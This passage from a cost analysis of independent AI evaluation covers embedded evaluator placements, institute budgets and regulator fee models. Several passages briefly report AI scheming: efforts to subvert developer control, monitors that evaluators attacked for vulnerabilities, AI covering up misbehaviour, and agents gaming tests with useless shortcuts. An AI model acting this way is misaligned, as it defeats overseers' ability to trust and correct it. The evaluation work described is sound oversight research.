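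A trial of this size might cost about $620,000 before laboratory space, materials and insurance. The estimate assumes $184,000 for participants, each paid $30 an hour for 40 hours, and $438,000 for five supervising scientists, each working three months at $350,000 a year all-in (author's arithmetic). It isn't Active Site's budget. The building could change the total a great deal, and a later section covers laboratories and secure rooms.

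The number of participants depends on how small an effect the trial should detect. If half of the unassisted group succeeds, a trial needs about 93 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% in the assisted group, at the usual significance level. Detecting a rise to 60% takes about 390 in each group (author's calculation). At the same cost per person, the larger trial would cost about $3.2 million. A small trial that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one. Results also apply to the models used at the time, so a trial with models from mid-2025 provides little evidence about those of late 2026, and repeating it costs nearly as much as the original.

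### Embedded placements

Placing evaluators inside a company takes little equipment but a lot of labour, though short visits are still affordable. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026. In one, a staff member tested Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In the other, a different staff member worked with a Redwood Research employee on OpenAI's. At an all-in cost of $350,000 per person per year, the time inside the companies cost about $20,000 and $40,000 respectively (author's arithmetic), excluding preparation and write-up. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, so they look like good value.

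METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a one-month assessment of risks from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain-of-thought. The cost of designing the assessment was spread over four developers, which isn't possible with a long placement at one company.

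OpenAI signed agreements for longer assessments with four organisations on 16 November 2026. The one with Apollo Research, which specialises in scheming (a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend), has the clearest terms. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. They will examine four claims:

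- Training did not reward models for subverting their developer's control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

If all six people work full-time, the pilot takes two person-years. That costs about $0.7 million at an all-in rate of $350,000 per person-year, or $1.8 million at $900,000, which is closer to what a frontier developer pays (author's arithmetic). These totals are illustrations, not contract prices. They work out to $175,000 to $450,000 for each of the four claims.

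OpenAI will supply Apollo with computing, tools, unreleased models, intermediate versions, training data and monitoring records. Access is limited to agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can propose names. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that follow-up questions about confidential information must go through OpenAI.

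Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo confirms it independently. Independent confirmation adds labour, because a researcher might need days to confirm an answer that an employee gave in five minutes.

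METR's placement at Anthropic is broader. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six evaluators have company hardware, office space and internal tools much like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, the company also encourages its employees to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues. METR may publish without approval and say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. If all six worked on the placement full-time for a year, their time would cost $2.1 million at the lower rate and $5.4 million at the higher one (author's arithmetic). METR will also assess OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

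Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The narrower terms make the work easier to budget because Apollo knows which four claims it has to examine, whereas METR's review of Anthropic could take any number of years.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the arrangement. He told Global Security Mag that six people can't audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would leave a lot unread. He is right if the aim is to vouch for the whole company, but six people may be plenty for a question as narrow as one of Apollo's.

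The host also pays for the time its staff spend preparing data, answering questions and reviewing drafts for confidential material. If OpenAI assigned the equivalent of two full-time employees to Apollo's pilot, at $900,000 a year each, four months of their time would cost $600,000 (author's assumption and arithmetic). That is nearly as much as the evaluators' time costs at the lower rate.

### How cost rises with assurance

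These placements help to roughly price the four AI Assurance Levels. The team sizes below are the author's assumptions. The lower end of AAL-2 matches Apollo's pilot, which has roughly AAL-2 access but covers only one subject.

| Level | Assumed team | Labour at $350,000 | Labour at $900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | 3 to 6 people for one to three months | $0.09–0.5 million | $0.2–1.4 million |
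| AAL-2 | 6 to 12 people for four months to a year | $0.7–4.2 million | $1.8–10.8 million |
| AAL-3 | 15 to 30 people, continuously | $5.3–10.5 million a year | $13.5–27 million a year |
| AAL-4 | 30 to 60 people, continuously | $10.5–21 million a year | $27–54 million a year |

The figures cover only labour. New evaluations cost extra, and a full audit may need several. For example, OpenAI arranged outside tests of GPT-5 in areas including autonomy, deception, planning laboratory work and offensive cybersecurity. Each new area needs its own tasks and perhaps its own baselines.

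The AAL-1 and AAL-2 rows are more reliable than the others. Nobody knows how many people an AAL-3 audit would take, so the AAL-3 row is based on a team two and a half to five times the size of METR's team at Anthropic. Three years of such an audit at the lower rate would cost $16–32 million. At AAL-4, tamper-evident records across every data centre could easily cost more than the staff, but the table omits this cost because the equipment is largely unproven.

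### What automation can replace

Computers have already replaced people in running most tests and scoring some of them. FrontierMath Erdős has taken this unusually far by requiring models to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check them, so no mathematician has to grade the attempts. But the mathematician Thomas Bloom still had to choose the 68 problems. Epoch AI had AI translate 18 of them into Lean and is seeking experts to review the translations.

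Automatic checking also changes what the test measures. One AI-generated proof of an earlier problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find the right argument and still run out of money while translating it into Lean.

Most safety questions have no automatic checker like Lean. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, but people decide whether the model cheated. Human judgement also mattered in METR's July study. Several of the agents' shortcuts looked like progress in the test but would have been useless in practice, and the volunteer who maintains the project thought that only about 70% of the best models' contributions were usable.

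Software could also address part of Krell's objection by processing the documents that six people don't have time to read. The evaluators would then depend on a model to pick out what was important, and that model might come from the company they were auditing. METR warned in October that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour. Its three-week exercises suggest a sensible way of dividing the work, with automated monitors reading everything and people testing the monitors by attacking them.

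If AI halved the staff time for each model in the hypothetical 30-task evaluation and cut the cost of writing tasks by three-quarters, the first evaluation would cost about $750,000 instead of $1.1 million (author's arithmetic). Human baselines, which a model can't supply, would account for $540,000 of that.

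## What do governments and independent evaluators spend today?

UK AISI has a budget of £66 million a year, about eight times the roughly $11 million of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The non-profit METR spent $8.2 million in 2024 and has since collected pledges of about $71 million. These sums are not directly comparable, because the British figure is a standing annual budget, the American one depends on a yearly vote in Congress, and the pledges to METR may take years to turn into spending.

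### Public bodies

The UK AI Security Institute says its funding is £66 million per financial year. It has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy teams. The money pays for both testing models and research on making them safer. The institute is also distributing more than £15 million in grants. It is unclear whether the grants come out of the £66 million or how many years they cover.

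CAISI is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In a statement accompanying the spending law for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), Congress directed NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, and "up to $10,000,000" on expanding its AI work through CAISI (Federal Budget IQ, *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce Justice and Science bill*). The $10 million is a ceiling, but Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and its co-signatories treated it as a fixed allocation when they wrote to Congress in April to ask for more.

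In NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, CAISI has an existing base of $11 million and the whole AI programme has $56 million for 2026. Both figures are $1 million higher than those in the congressional statement, and the same extra million may explain both gaps.

An appropriation also differs from what an agency spends. In fiscal 2025 Congress gave NIST's AI programme $51 million, but NIST committed only $38.2 million that year. For 2026 it planned to commit $70 million, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, which presumably includes the leftover money. CAISI may also have benefited from $4.3 million that the General Services Administration transferred to NIST in 2025 for modernising information technology. NIST records that transfer for its research programmes as a whole, so CAISI's share, if any, isn't shown.

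The official figures for the European Commission's AI Office are for staff. The office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on AI safety*. Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen gave these numbers to a member of the European Parliament who had asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. She said most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Some of Europe's capacity lies outside the AI Office. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

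Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea, India, Australia and France also have their own institutes, so total public spending is higher than the British, American and EU figures combined.

### CAISI's two figures for 2027

The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 would more than double CAISI's funding, but NIST has published two figures for the new total. The budget submission adds $16 million to CAISI's $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from NIST's budget and policy offices, lists the new total as $28 million, up from the same base.

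The difference is probably an inflation adjustment. NIST's AI programme would grow by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million. About $16.05 million of that is new money for CAISI, and the other $0.95 million covers higher costs across the existing AI programme. The slides seem to count the full $17 million as CAISI's. If so, $27 million is the better figure for what CAISI would have.

Congress had not settled the matter by mid-2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to fedbudgetguy in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*. The committee sent the bill, *H.R. 8845* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), to the full House two days later. Gates and Szakal put the bill's funding for NIST's laboratory programmes at $725.4 million, close to the president's request but 14% below the 2026 level (author's arithmetic).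 Any increase for CAISI would therefore have to come from a smaller total. On 16 June they still listed both chambers' work as in progress.

Separately, the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June for a bill that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, and the committee put off possible changes to that amount. The $20 million is less than the president requested, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

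### Private evaluators

In 2024, METR received $13.6 million in contributions and had $8.2 million in expenses, half of which were salaries, according to its latest tax filing (ProPublica, *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*). The expenses figure understates the cost of METR's work that year, because a related organisation paid six of the listed staff and officers a further $458,000 in total (author's arithmetic).

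In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, according to CNBC. That is more than five times its contributions for all of 2024, but a commitment may not be recorded as a contribution in the year it is announced. For example, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR's 2024 contributions from all donors were less than its share of that pledge, so at least $3.4 million of the share must fall outside that year's accounts (author's arithmetic).

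METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff. If it had 50, at an all-in cost of $350,000 each, the new commitments would last about four years. At the $900,000 each that a frontier developer might pay, they would last about 19 months (author's arithmetic). METR's *Why donate?* rules out donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. This protects METR's independence, but it excludes many of the people who know the field best and can afford to give.

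Transluce, a San Francisco non-profit that builds tools for examining AI systems, is smaller. Its first tax filing, republished on the website Siviq, covers 29 May to 31 December 2024. In that period Transluce took in $6.9 million, spent $1.7 million and had seven employees. Information technology made up 28% of its spending, a large share for such a small organisation, which reflects how much of this work runs on computers.

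Transluce has since tried to grow quickly. Manifund's *Transluce fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, a fundraising appeal from around the end of 2025, has a target of $11 million for the year. At the time, about 20% of Transluce's funding came from earned revenue, and its clients included the AI Office. The appeal also breaks down how Transluce would use the money, which is rare in this field. It planned to put 60% into expanding its existing research and 15% into evaluating new models and risks of acute public concern. On an $11 million budget, that 15% is $1.65 million (author's arithmetic). Counting the full $11 million as spending on evaluations would overstate that spending almost sevenfold, although the research also produces tools that make later evaluations cheaper.

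Vals AI, a commercial evaluator, raised $40 million in August 2026. Inc. Russia reports that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was the lead investor and that Vals's revenue had grown eightfold compared with 2025. Its staff had grown from eight to 25, and it planned to hire another 10 to 15. CNBC later reported a staff of roughly 30. Investors expect a return, so Vals will presumably spend much of the money on sales and products. Most of its tests measure how well models do work in law, finance and software. It also runs cybersecurity and biosecurity tests, the only part of its work that is clearly the same kind as METR's or UK AISI's.

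### Budgets and staff compared

| Organisation | Sum | Year | Staff | What the sum covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million (about $88 million) | Per financial year | Over 100 technical, plus others | The institute's testing, research and policy work | AI Security Institute |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million; $11 million in NIST's accounts | Fiscal 2026 | Part of the 93 posts in the next row | Testing, research and standards | Federal Budget IQ; NIST |
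| NIST's whole AI programme | $56 million | Fiscal 2026 | 93 posts | CAISI and all other AI measurement work | NIST |
| AI Office | – | 2026 | Over 140, including over 40 in the safety unit | – | Pisonero Hernández |
| METR | $13.6 million received, $8.2 million spent | 2024 | – | Research and evaluations, without donated model use | ProPublica |
| METR | About $71 million | Six months to August 2026 | Fewer than 50 | Commitments from donors | CNBC |
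| Transluce | $6.9 million received, $1.7 million spent | 29 May to 31 December 2024 | 7 | Start-up costs, research and tools | Siviq |
| Vals AI | $40 million | August 2026 | 25 to 30 | Investment in the company | CNBC; Inc. Russia |

The conversion for UK AISI assumes $1.33 to the pound, as do the comparisons below.

UK AISI, CAISI, the AI Office's safety unit and METR together spend roughly $130 million a year, of which the UK pays two-thirds (author's arithmetic). UK AISI accounts for $88 million and CAISI for $11 million. The safety unit and METR would cost $14 million and $17.5 million if they have 40 and 50 people respectively, at $350,000 each. The field as a whole spends more, because this total leaves out the other national institutes and evaluators such as Apollo Research. Including them would lower the British share, but the UK government would probably still be paying for a large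 part of the world's independent testing.

### Spending per employee

Dividing money by staff gives results that range from $165,000 to $1.4 million, and both extremes come from METR.

| Organisation | Calculation (author's arithmetic) | Per employee |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million ÷ 100 technical staff | £660,000 (about $880,000) |
| NIST's AI programme, 2026 | $56 million ÷ 82 full-time equivalents | $683,000 |
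| CAISI's requested expansion | $16.1 million ÷ 25 full-time equivalents | $642,000 |
| Transluce, 2024 | $2.9 million at a yearly rate ÷ 7 employees | $409,000 |
| METR, 2024 spending | $8.2 million ÷ 50 staff in 2026 | $165,000 |
| METR, 2026 commitments | $71 million ÷ 50 staff in 2026 | $1.4 million |

METR's low figure comes from dividing old spending by a newer and probably larger staff. It is less than METR paid several of its technical staff in 2024, so it can't be the full cost of employing a technical staff member. The high figure comes from dividing what may be several years of funding by a single year's staff. Neither figure is usable, though both are easy to calculate from the headline numbers alone.

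The British figure is too high for a different reason. It leaves out non-technical staff. If the institute had 60 of them (a guess), the average would fall to about £410,000 ($550,000) per person, which would still include grants and any computing the institute buys.

Under NIST's plan for expanding CAISI, pay and benefits for new staff make up only 32% of the increase, at $5.1 million, or about $203,000 per full-time equivalent. Another $3 million would go to research contracts, $2.1 million to other outside services, $1.9 million to communications and utilities, and $1.8 million to equipment. Much of the testing capacity would therefore consist of contractors and machines. The average increase per person also depends on when people start. NIST wants to fill 34 posts but expects them to amount to only 25 full-time equivalents in the first year. Divided among all 34 posts, the increase is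 $472,000 per post.

Transluce's figure of $409,000 per person, by contrast, is probably too low for a full year of one person's work, because a tax filing counts everyone who worked for the organisation during the period, including people who joined near the end.

These ratios are consistent with the all-in cost of $350,000 per evaluator that earlier estimates used, because that rate excludes computing, contractors and grants. An institute that budgeted only $350,000 per head could hire people but might struggle to run many tests.

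### Shares of government spending

The gap between Britain and the United States is even wider as a share of public spending. The American federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year and the British public sector roughly £1.3 trillion (the author's round figures). CAISI therefore gets about $1.60 of every million dollars, and UK AISI gets about £50 of every million pounds, a share some 30 times as large.

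Part of this gap comes from how the two countries organise the work. CAISI is one centre within NIST, whose whole AI programme gets about $8 per million. The British total also includes local government and health care, while the American one leaves out state spending. Adding state spending would widen the gap.

The share of government spending measures priority and is a poor guide to whether a budget is sufficient. The cost of testing depends on how many models there are and how hard they are to test, and a large country faces the same handful of frontier developers as a small one. The United States could match UK AISI's budget with about $12.60 of every million dollars of federal spending (author's arithmetic).

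CAISI's share of NIST's budget is an even less reliable guide. It would rise more than fivefold, from 0.6% in 2026 to 3.2% under the 2027 request, but CAISI's own funding would grow only about two and a half times. The rest of the increase in share would come from cuts elsewhere in NIST's budget. The request removes all funding for projects that Congress had picked out individually, which totaled $663 million in 2026, 60 times CAISI's funding.

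Comparing spending with output is more useful than any of these shares, though NIST's figures allow only a rough comparison. NIST expects to publish four rapid testing and evaluation reports on frontier models in 2027 with CAISI's existing $11 million base budget, or eight if the budget rises to $27 million. That is $2.75 million per report with the existing budget and about $3.4 million with the increase (author's arithmetic), two and a half to three times the $1.1 million estimated earlier for a new 30-task evaluation. But CAISI's budget also pays for research and standards work, and a centre that tests models for national security threats is unlikely to publish everything it finds.

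## What do other regulated industries pay for independent inspection?

Independent inspection costs between about 0.06% of revenue a year, for audits of listed companies' accounts, and 1.7%, for American nuclear reactors. If frontier developers have a combined annual revenue of $150 billion, a round figure assumed here for late 2026, the same shares would come to $90 million and $2.6 billion. Because the larger sum is almost 30 times the smaller, a proposal that AI companies pay what other industries pay means little unless it specifies which industry.

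| What inspectors check | Who employs them | Yearly cost | Industry revenue (author's estimate) | Share of revenue | Same share of $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of US nuclear reactors | Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | $686 million in fees, fiscal 2026 | $40 billion | 1.7% | $2.6 billion |
| Medical devices sold in the EU | 53 certifiers called notified bodies | €1.24 billion ($1.4 billion), estimated, 2025 | €170 billion | 0.73% | $1.1 billion |
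| New drugs in the US | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | $1.5 billion in fees, fiscal 2027 | $450 billion | 0.34% | $510 million |
| Soundness of US national banks | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) | $1.3 billion, fiscal 2025 | $670 billion | 0.19% | $290 million |
| Whether states divert nuclear material to weapons | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | €170 million ($196 million), estimated, 2026 | $130 billion | 0.15% | $230 million |
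| Accounts of US-listed companies | Private accounting firms | $18 billion, estimated | $30 trillion | 0.06% | $90 million |

All the shares are the author's rough calculations. The revenue estimates assume that nuclear electricity sells for $50 a megawatt-hour and that banks' revenue is 4% of their assets. The device cost assumes €200,000 for each of the 6,198 full-time staff whom the Austrian National Public Health Institute counted at notified bodies in December 2025. The safeguards figure assumes that nuclear verification takes two-fifths of the IAEA's operating budget. Both audit figures are order-of-magnitude guesses. The exchange rate used is $1.15 per euro. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages. If reactors sold their power at $80 a megawatt-hour, the nuclear share would drop to 1.1% but still be the highest.

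UK AISI, CAISI, the AI Office's safety unit and METR together spend roughly $130 million a year, or 0.09% of $150 billion, which is near the bottom of the range. Spending at the top of the range, $2.6 billion, isn't feasible yet because the field has too few people. At $350,000 a person, that budget would employ about 7,400 people, and the field had a few hundred at the start of 2026.

A share of revenue is also a poor way to set the budget for a single company, because a model doesn't get easier to test when its developer sells less. At 0.06%, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would pay $30 million a year, enough for an AAL-3 team even at $900,000 a person. A developer with $600 million, just above the Illinois threshold, would pay $360,000, enough for an AAL-1 audit (author's arithmetic).

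### What a resident inspector costs

The closest older equivalent of an embedded evaluator is the resident inspector, a regulator's employee who works permanently at the site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps at least two at every operating nuclear plant, where they observe daily operations and respond to events. According to NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the agency bills $337 an hour and expects 1,481 productive hours a year from each employee who works directly on its programmes. One such employee therefore costs about $499,000 a year. Pay and benefits account for $228,000 of that (author's arithmetic), and the rest covers support staff and corporate overhead.

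Two resident inspectors therefore cost about $1 million a year, but a site with two reactors pays an average of $14.4 million in fees. NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) gives a figure of 2,012 hours a year for standard inspections at such a site. At the hourly rate, these inspections cost $678,000, or about 5% of the fees (author's arithmetic). Most of the rest pays for other work, such as licensing reviews and research. Teams of specialists also visit from regional offices to support the resident inspectors, and one engineering inspection takes six people.

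METR's six evaluators at Anthropic would cost $3 million a year at the NRC's rate. Six is more than the NRC's minimum of two inspectors per plant, but METR has fewer than 50 staff in total, while the NRC has about 1,580 working directly on its programmes. This is a partial answer to Krell's complaint that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Two people can usefully watch a nuclear plant because a large agency has already decided what they should look for.

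Bank supervision costs a similar amount per person. The OCC examines 961 national banks and savings associations and 49 branches and agencies of foreign banks, which together hold about $16.7 trillion. According to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report FY 2027*, it spent $1.302 billion in fiscal 2025 and had 3,482 full-time equivalents, or $374,000 each (author's arithmetic). OCC (2026) counted 3,138 employees in its 2025 annual report, 66% of them examiners. That total is probably lower because staff left during the year. Dividing the spending by about 2,070 examiners gives $629,000 per examiner.

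The OCC stations some examiners permanently at the largest banks, and Anthropic had this arrangement in mind when it described its own. A team of ten would cost $3.7 million a year at the OCC's average cost per employee, or $6.3 million at its average cost per examiner (author's arithmetic). The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation also supervise banks, so the 0.19% in the table understates the total cost of bank supervision.

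The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation established by Congress, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Its 2026 budget is $362.1 million (PCAOB, 2025). Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move* reports that the board expects its headcount to fall from 864 to 817 over the year. At the average of those two figures, the budget is about $431,000 per person (author's arithmetic). The board adds roughly 2% to the estimated $18 billion that companies pay their auditors. Supervising a private audit market therefore costs little compared with the audits, though a market of eight AI developers would have far fewer audits over which to spread a supervisor's fixed costs.

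A government that wants 50 people testing models might need $25 million to $31 million a year, before computing costs, at the NRC's and OCC's rates for frontline staff, compared with $17.5 million at $350,000 per person (author's arithmetic).

### How regulators recover their costs

Firms pay all or most of the cost in five of the six systems. Cost recovery means financing a regulator through fees on the firms it oversees, and the NRC has the most mechanical form of it. Federal law requires the NRC to recover about 100% of its budget, excluding certain activities such as international work and some homeland security. In fiscal 2026 it must collect $818.8 million of its $971.5 million budget, or 84% (author's arithmetic).

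The NRC bills licensees by the hour for work that benefits them individually, including inspections and licence reviews, and expects to collect $188.2 million this way. It divides the remaining cost of regulating each class of licensee among that class's members as an annual fee. For an operating reactor, the fee is $5.554 million, up from $5.319 million in 2025. It rose partly because hourly billing fell and the annual fee has to make up the difference. The Palisades plant in Michigan returned to service, which held the fee down slightly by spreading the cost over 95 reactors instead of 94.

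Such a system would be less stable with eight frontier developers. If one left the market and the regulator's costs stayed the same, each of the other seven would pay 14% more (author's arithmetic). But the fees need not be large. CAISI's requested $27 million for 2027, split equally among eight developers, would be $3.4 million each, less than one reactor's annual fee.

It would also be less than the fee for a single new drug. The FDA charges $4,600,753 in fiscal 2027 to review an application that requires clinical data, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The agency estimates that base fee revenue for its prescription drug programme will be $1.515 billion that year. Companies also pay a yearly fee for certain approved products, which FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists as $442,213 for fiscal 2026.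 The yearly fee gives the agency income even when few applications arrive. An AI regulator that charged only for each new model would lack that income, even though a model can need retesting long after its release.

Regulators often charge smaller or newer firms less. In 2026, the FDA charged half as much for applications that don't require clinical data. Congress requires the NRC to charge developers of advanced reactors a reduced rate, currently $154 an hour, and bars it from recovering the difference from other licensees. Taxpayers therefore cover part of the cost of reviewing new designs. A similar discount could make a proper audit affordable for AI developers with little revenue.

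Fees protect a regulator from Congress's yearly budget fights, but not from a government that wants lighter supervision. The OCC gets no money from Congress and about 94% of its funding from assessments on banks. It ended fiscal 2025 with a balance of $1.76 billion, enough for 16 months at that year's rate of spending (author's arithmetic). It still expects its staff to fall by a fifth, to 2,767 full-time equivalents in 2026, and lists reducing regulatory burden among its priorities. In September 2025 it cut its assessment rates by 22% for bank assets above $40 billion, and Reg Report's *No changes for '26 assessment rates at OCC* (2025) says the lower rates will stay in place in 2026.

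The PCAOB had a similar year. Its support fees, which come mostly from listed companies and partly from broker-dealers, fell from $375.9 million to $306 million after pressure from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve its budget. Fee laws can also expire. Congress must renew the drug fees every five years, and the current term ends in September 2027, according to FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*.

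The IAEA shows the weakness of relying on member states' assessed contributions. Its operating regular budget for all programmes is €436.1 million, according to IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027*. The EU complained in EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* that states still owed €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of the year's assessment. The agency will probably need more money because the amount of nuclear material under safeguards keeps growing, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*. An international AI evaluator funded the same way would be legally required to inspect but could not reliably make its members pay for the inspections.

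### Why the comparisons fail

The older systems rely on standards that change slowly. In 1999 the NRC's staff divided reactor safety into seven areas, and in 2026 they concluded that these still covered what matters. They also had 25 years of records to help them decide how much inspection was enough. Events that could have led to a serious accident had fallen by about 60% since 2000, and emergency shutdowns had occurred at half their earlier rate since 2020. The average yearly number of inspection findings above the lowest level of significance had been 70% lower since 2015 than before.

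The staff used this record to recommend a 38% cut in standard inspection hours. The NRC adopted the cut in March but kept two resident inspectors at each plant (NRC 2026). A two-reactor site would get about 1,250 hours a year, worth $420,000 at the current rate (author's arithmetic). The evidence is imperfect, since some of the drop in serious findings came from a re-evaluation of the security thresholds, and at least one person at the agency formally objected to a change in how inspectors screen minor findings. But nobody could attempt this calculation for frontier AI, because METR's task suite was already unreliable for the strongest models in 2026. Evaluators therefore can't compare this year's results with those of 2025 the way the NRC compares shutdowns. The NRC is also cautious about unfamiliar technology, and has not yet decided whether the next generation of reactors will need resident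 inspectors.

Most of these regulators also examine many similar things, so they can spread the cost of developing an inspection method across, for example, 95 operating reactors or about 1,000 banks. In the hypothetical 30-task evaluation, writing the tasks and measuring human baselines cost $900,000. That would be about $9,500 per model across 95 models, but it is $112,500 per model across eight (author's arithmetic), provided the tasks remain useful that long.

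Product cycles matter for a similar reason. A company that sells a new drug for ten years pays the equivalent of $460,000 a year for the FDA's review, while a developer that replaces a model after a year would have to recover the whole cost of such a review in that year (author's arithmetic). A long review is also easier to tolerate when the product will sell for years. A drug stays the same after approval, but a developer can alter a model's safeguards the day after a test, as happened with GPT-5.5.

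The 0.34% for drugs also understates the cost of a comparable AI evaluation, because the fee leaves out most of the cost of producing the evidence. The manufacturer runs the clinical trials and the FDA reviews the results, whereas AI evaluators often write the tests, run them and interpret the results themselves. Financial audit fees have the same gap, because the client's own accountants prepare the books. Checking whether a developer followed its safety framework is much like a financial audit, so the 0.06% may be a fair starting point for that narrow task, but it is a poor guide to the cost of finding out what a model can do.

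Nuclear safeguards resemble an AAL-4 audit in purpose, but IAEA inspectors look for material they can weigh, seal and count. Model weights are files that someone can secretly copy without changing the original. Safeguards inspectors also have access under agreements between states, and no such agreement exists for AI. The 0.15% is therefore the cost of verifying something easier to measure, in places inspectors already have the right to enter.

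### What happened when a duty arrived before the assessors

In April 2017 the EU adopted stricter rules for medical devices. For all but the lowest-risk devices, a manufacturer must hire a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices and the factories that make them. The 2017 regulation required every notified body to get a new designation. Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from the notified bodies' trade association, lists only 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021, when the rules began to apply, and 52 in 2025.

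Applications grew much faster than the certifiers could deal with them. The surveys behind Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission ordered, recorded the following totals since the first designations:

| Date | Applications | Certificates | Difference (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
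| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 | 1,616 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 6,130 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 12,247 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 17,540 |
| June 2025 | 32,920 | 14,831 | 18,089 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 14,888 |

The difference only approximates the number of applications still waiting, because the totals include applications that notified bodies refused or manufacturers withdrew, one application can lead to several certificates, and some notified bodies changed how they count. The trend is still clear, since the difference grew elevenfold between early 2021 and mid-2025, while the number of notified bodies roughly doubled. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the device's risk, because useful products would otherwise have disappeared from hospitals.

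The number of designated bodies turned out to be a poor measure of capacity. Of Team-NB's 41 members, two had issued more than 1,000 certificates by the end of 2025 and 33 had issued fewer than 300. In February 2026, 13 of the 52 notified bodies for general medical devices had not yet issued a certificate covering both a product and its manufacturer's quality system.

The wait is still long. In the 2026 survey, 51% of the notified bodies that had issued such combined certificates said a new one took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract, and another 31% said 19 to 24 months. A new EU regulation sets maximum times for the first time. The *EU MDR & IVDR Update* from the consultancy I3CGlobal lists limits of 30 days to review an application and sign a contract, 120 for the audit of the quality system, 90 for the technical documents and 20 for the decision. If the steps follow one another,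 the limits add up to 260 days, or under nine months (author's arithmetic), though notified bodies may not be able to meet them.

A lack of assessors explains only part of the delay. GMP Compliance's *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*, which reports figures from early 2025, found that manufacturers accounted for 58% of the time to a certificate on average, and notified bodies for 42%. In 2026, only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Insufficient resources made up about 6% of the reasons they gave for refusing applications (author's arithmetic), far behind incomplete paperwork and devices outside their remit. This count probably understates the shortage, since an overloaded notified body can make clients wait instead of refusing them. Still, the figures suggest that manufacturers also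 needed time to learn the new rules.

More than half of the EU's device companies had reduced their product ranges, according to a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, cited in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*. EY attributed the cuts to the complexity of the rules in general, so the shortage can't be the only cause here either.

The surge in work may now be ending, and certifiers that hired for the transition can't assume that demand will last. Team-NB reports the first fall in staff in more than a decade, with 8% fewer employees assessing devices in 2025 and 21% fewer subcontractors. The Austrian institute's count, which covers all notified bodies, shows that the total number of assessors barely changed in the second half of 2025, as a rise in employees offset a fall in contractors. AI assurance firms would be more exposed to a fall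 in demand, because they might have eight clients, while notified bodies have roughly 14,000.

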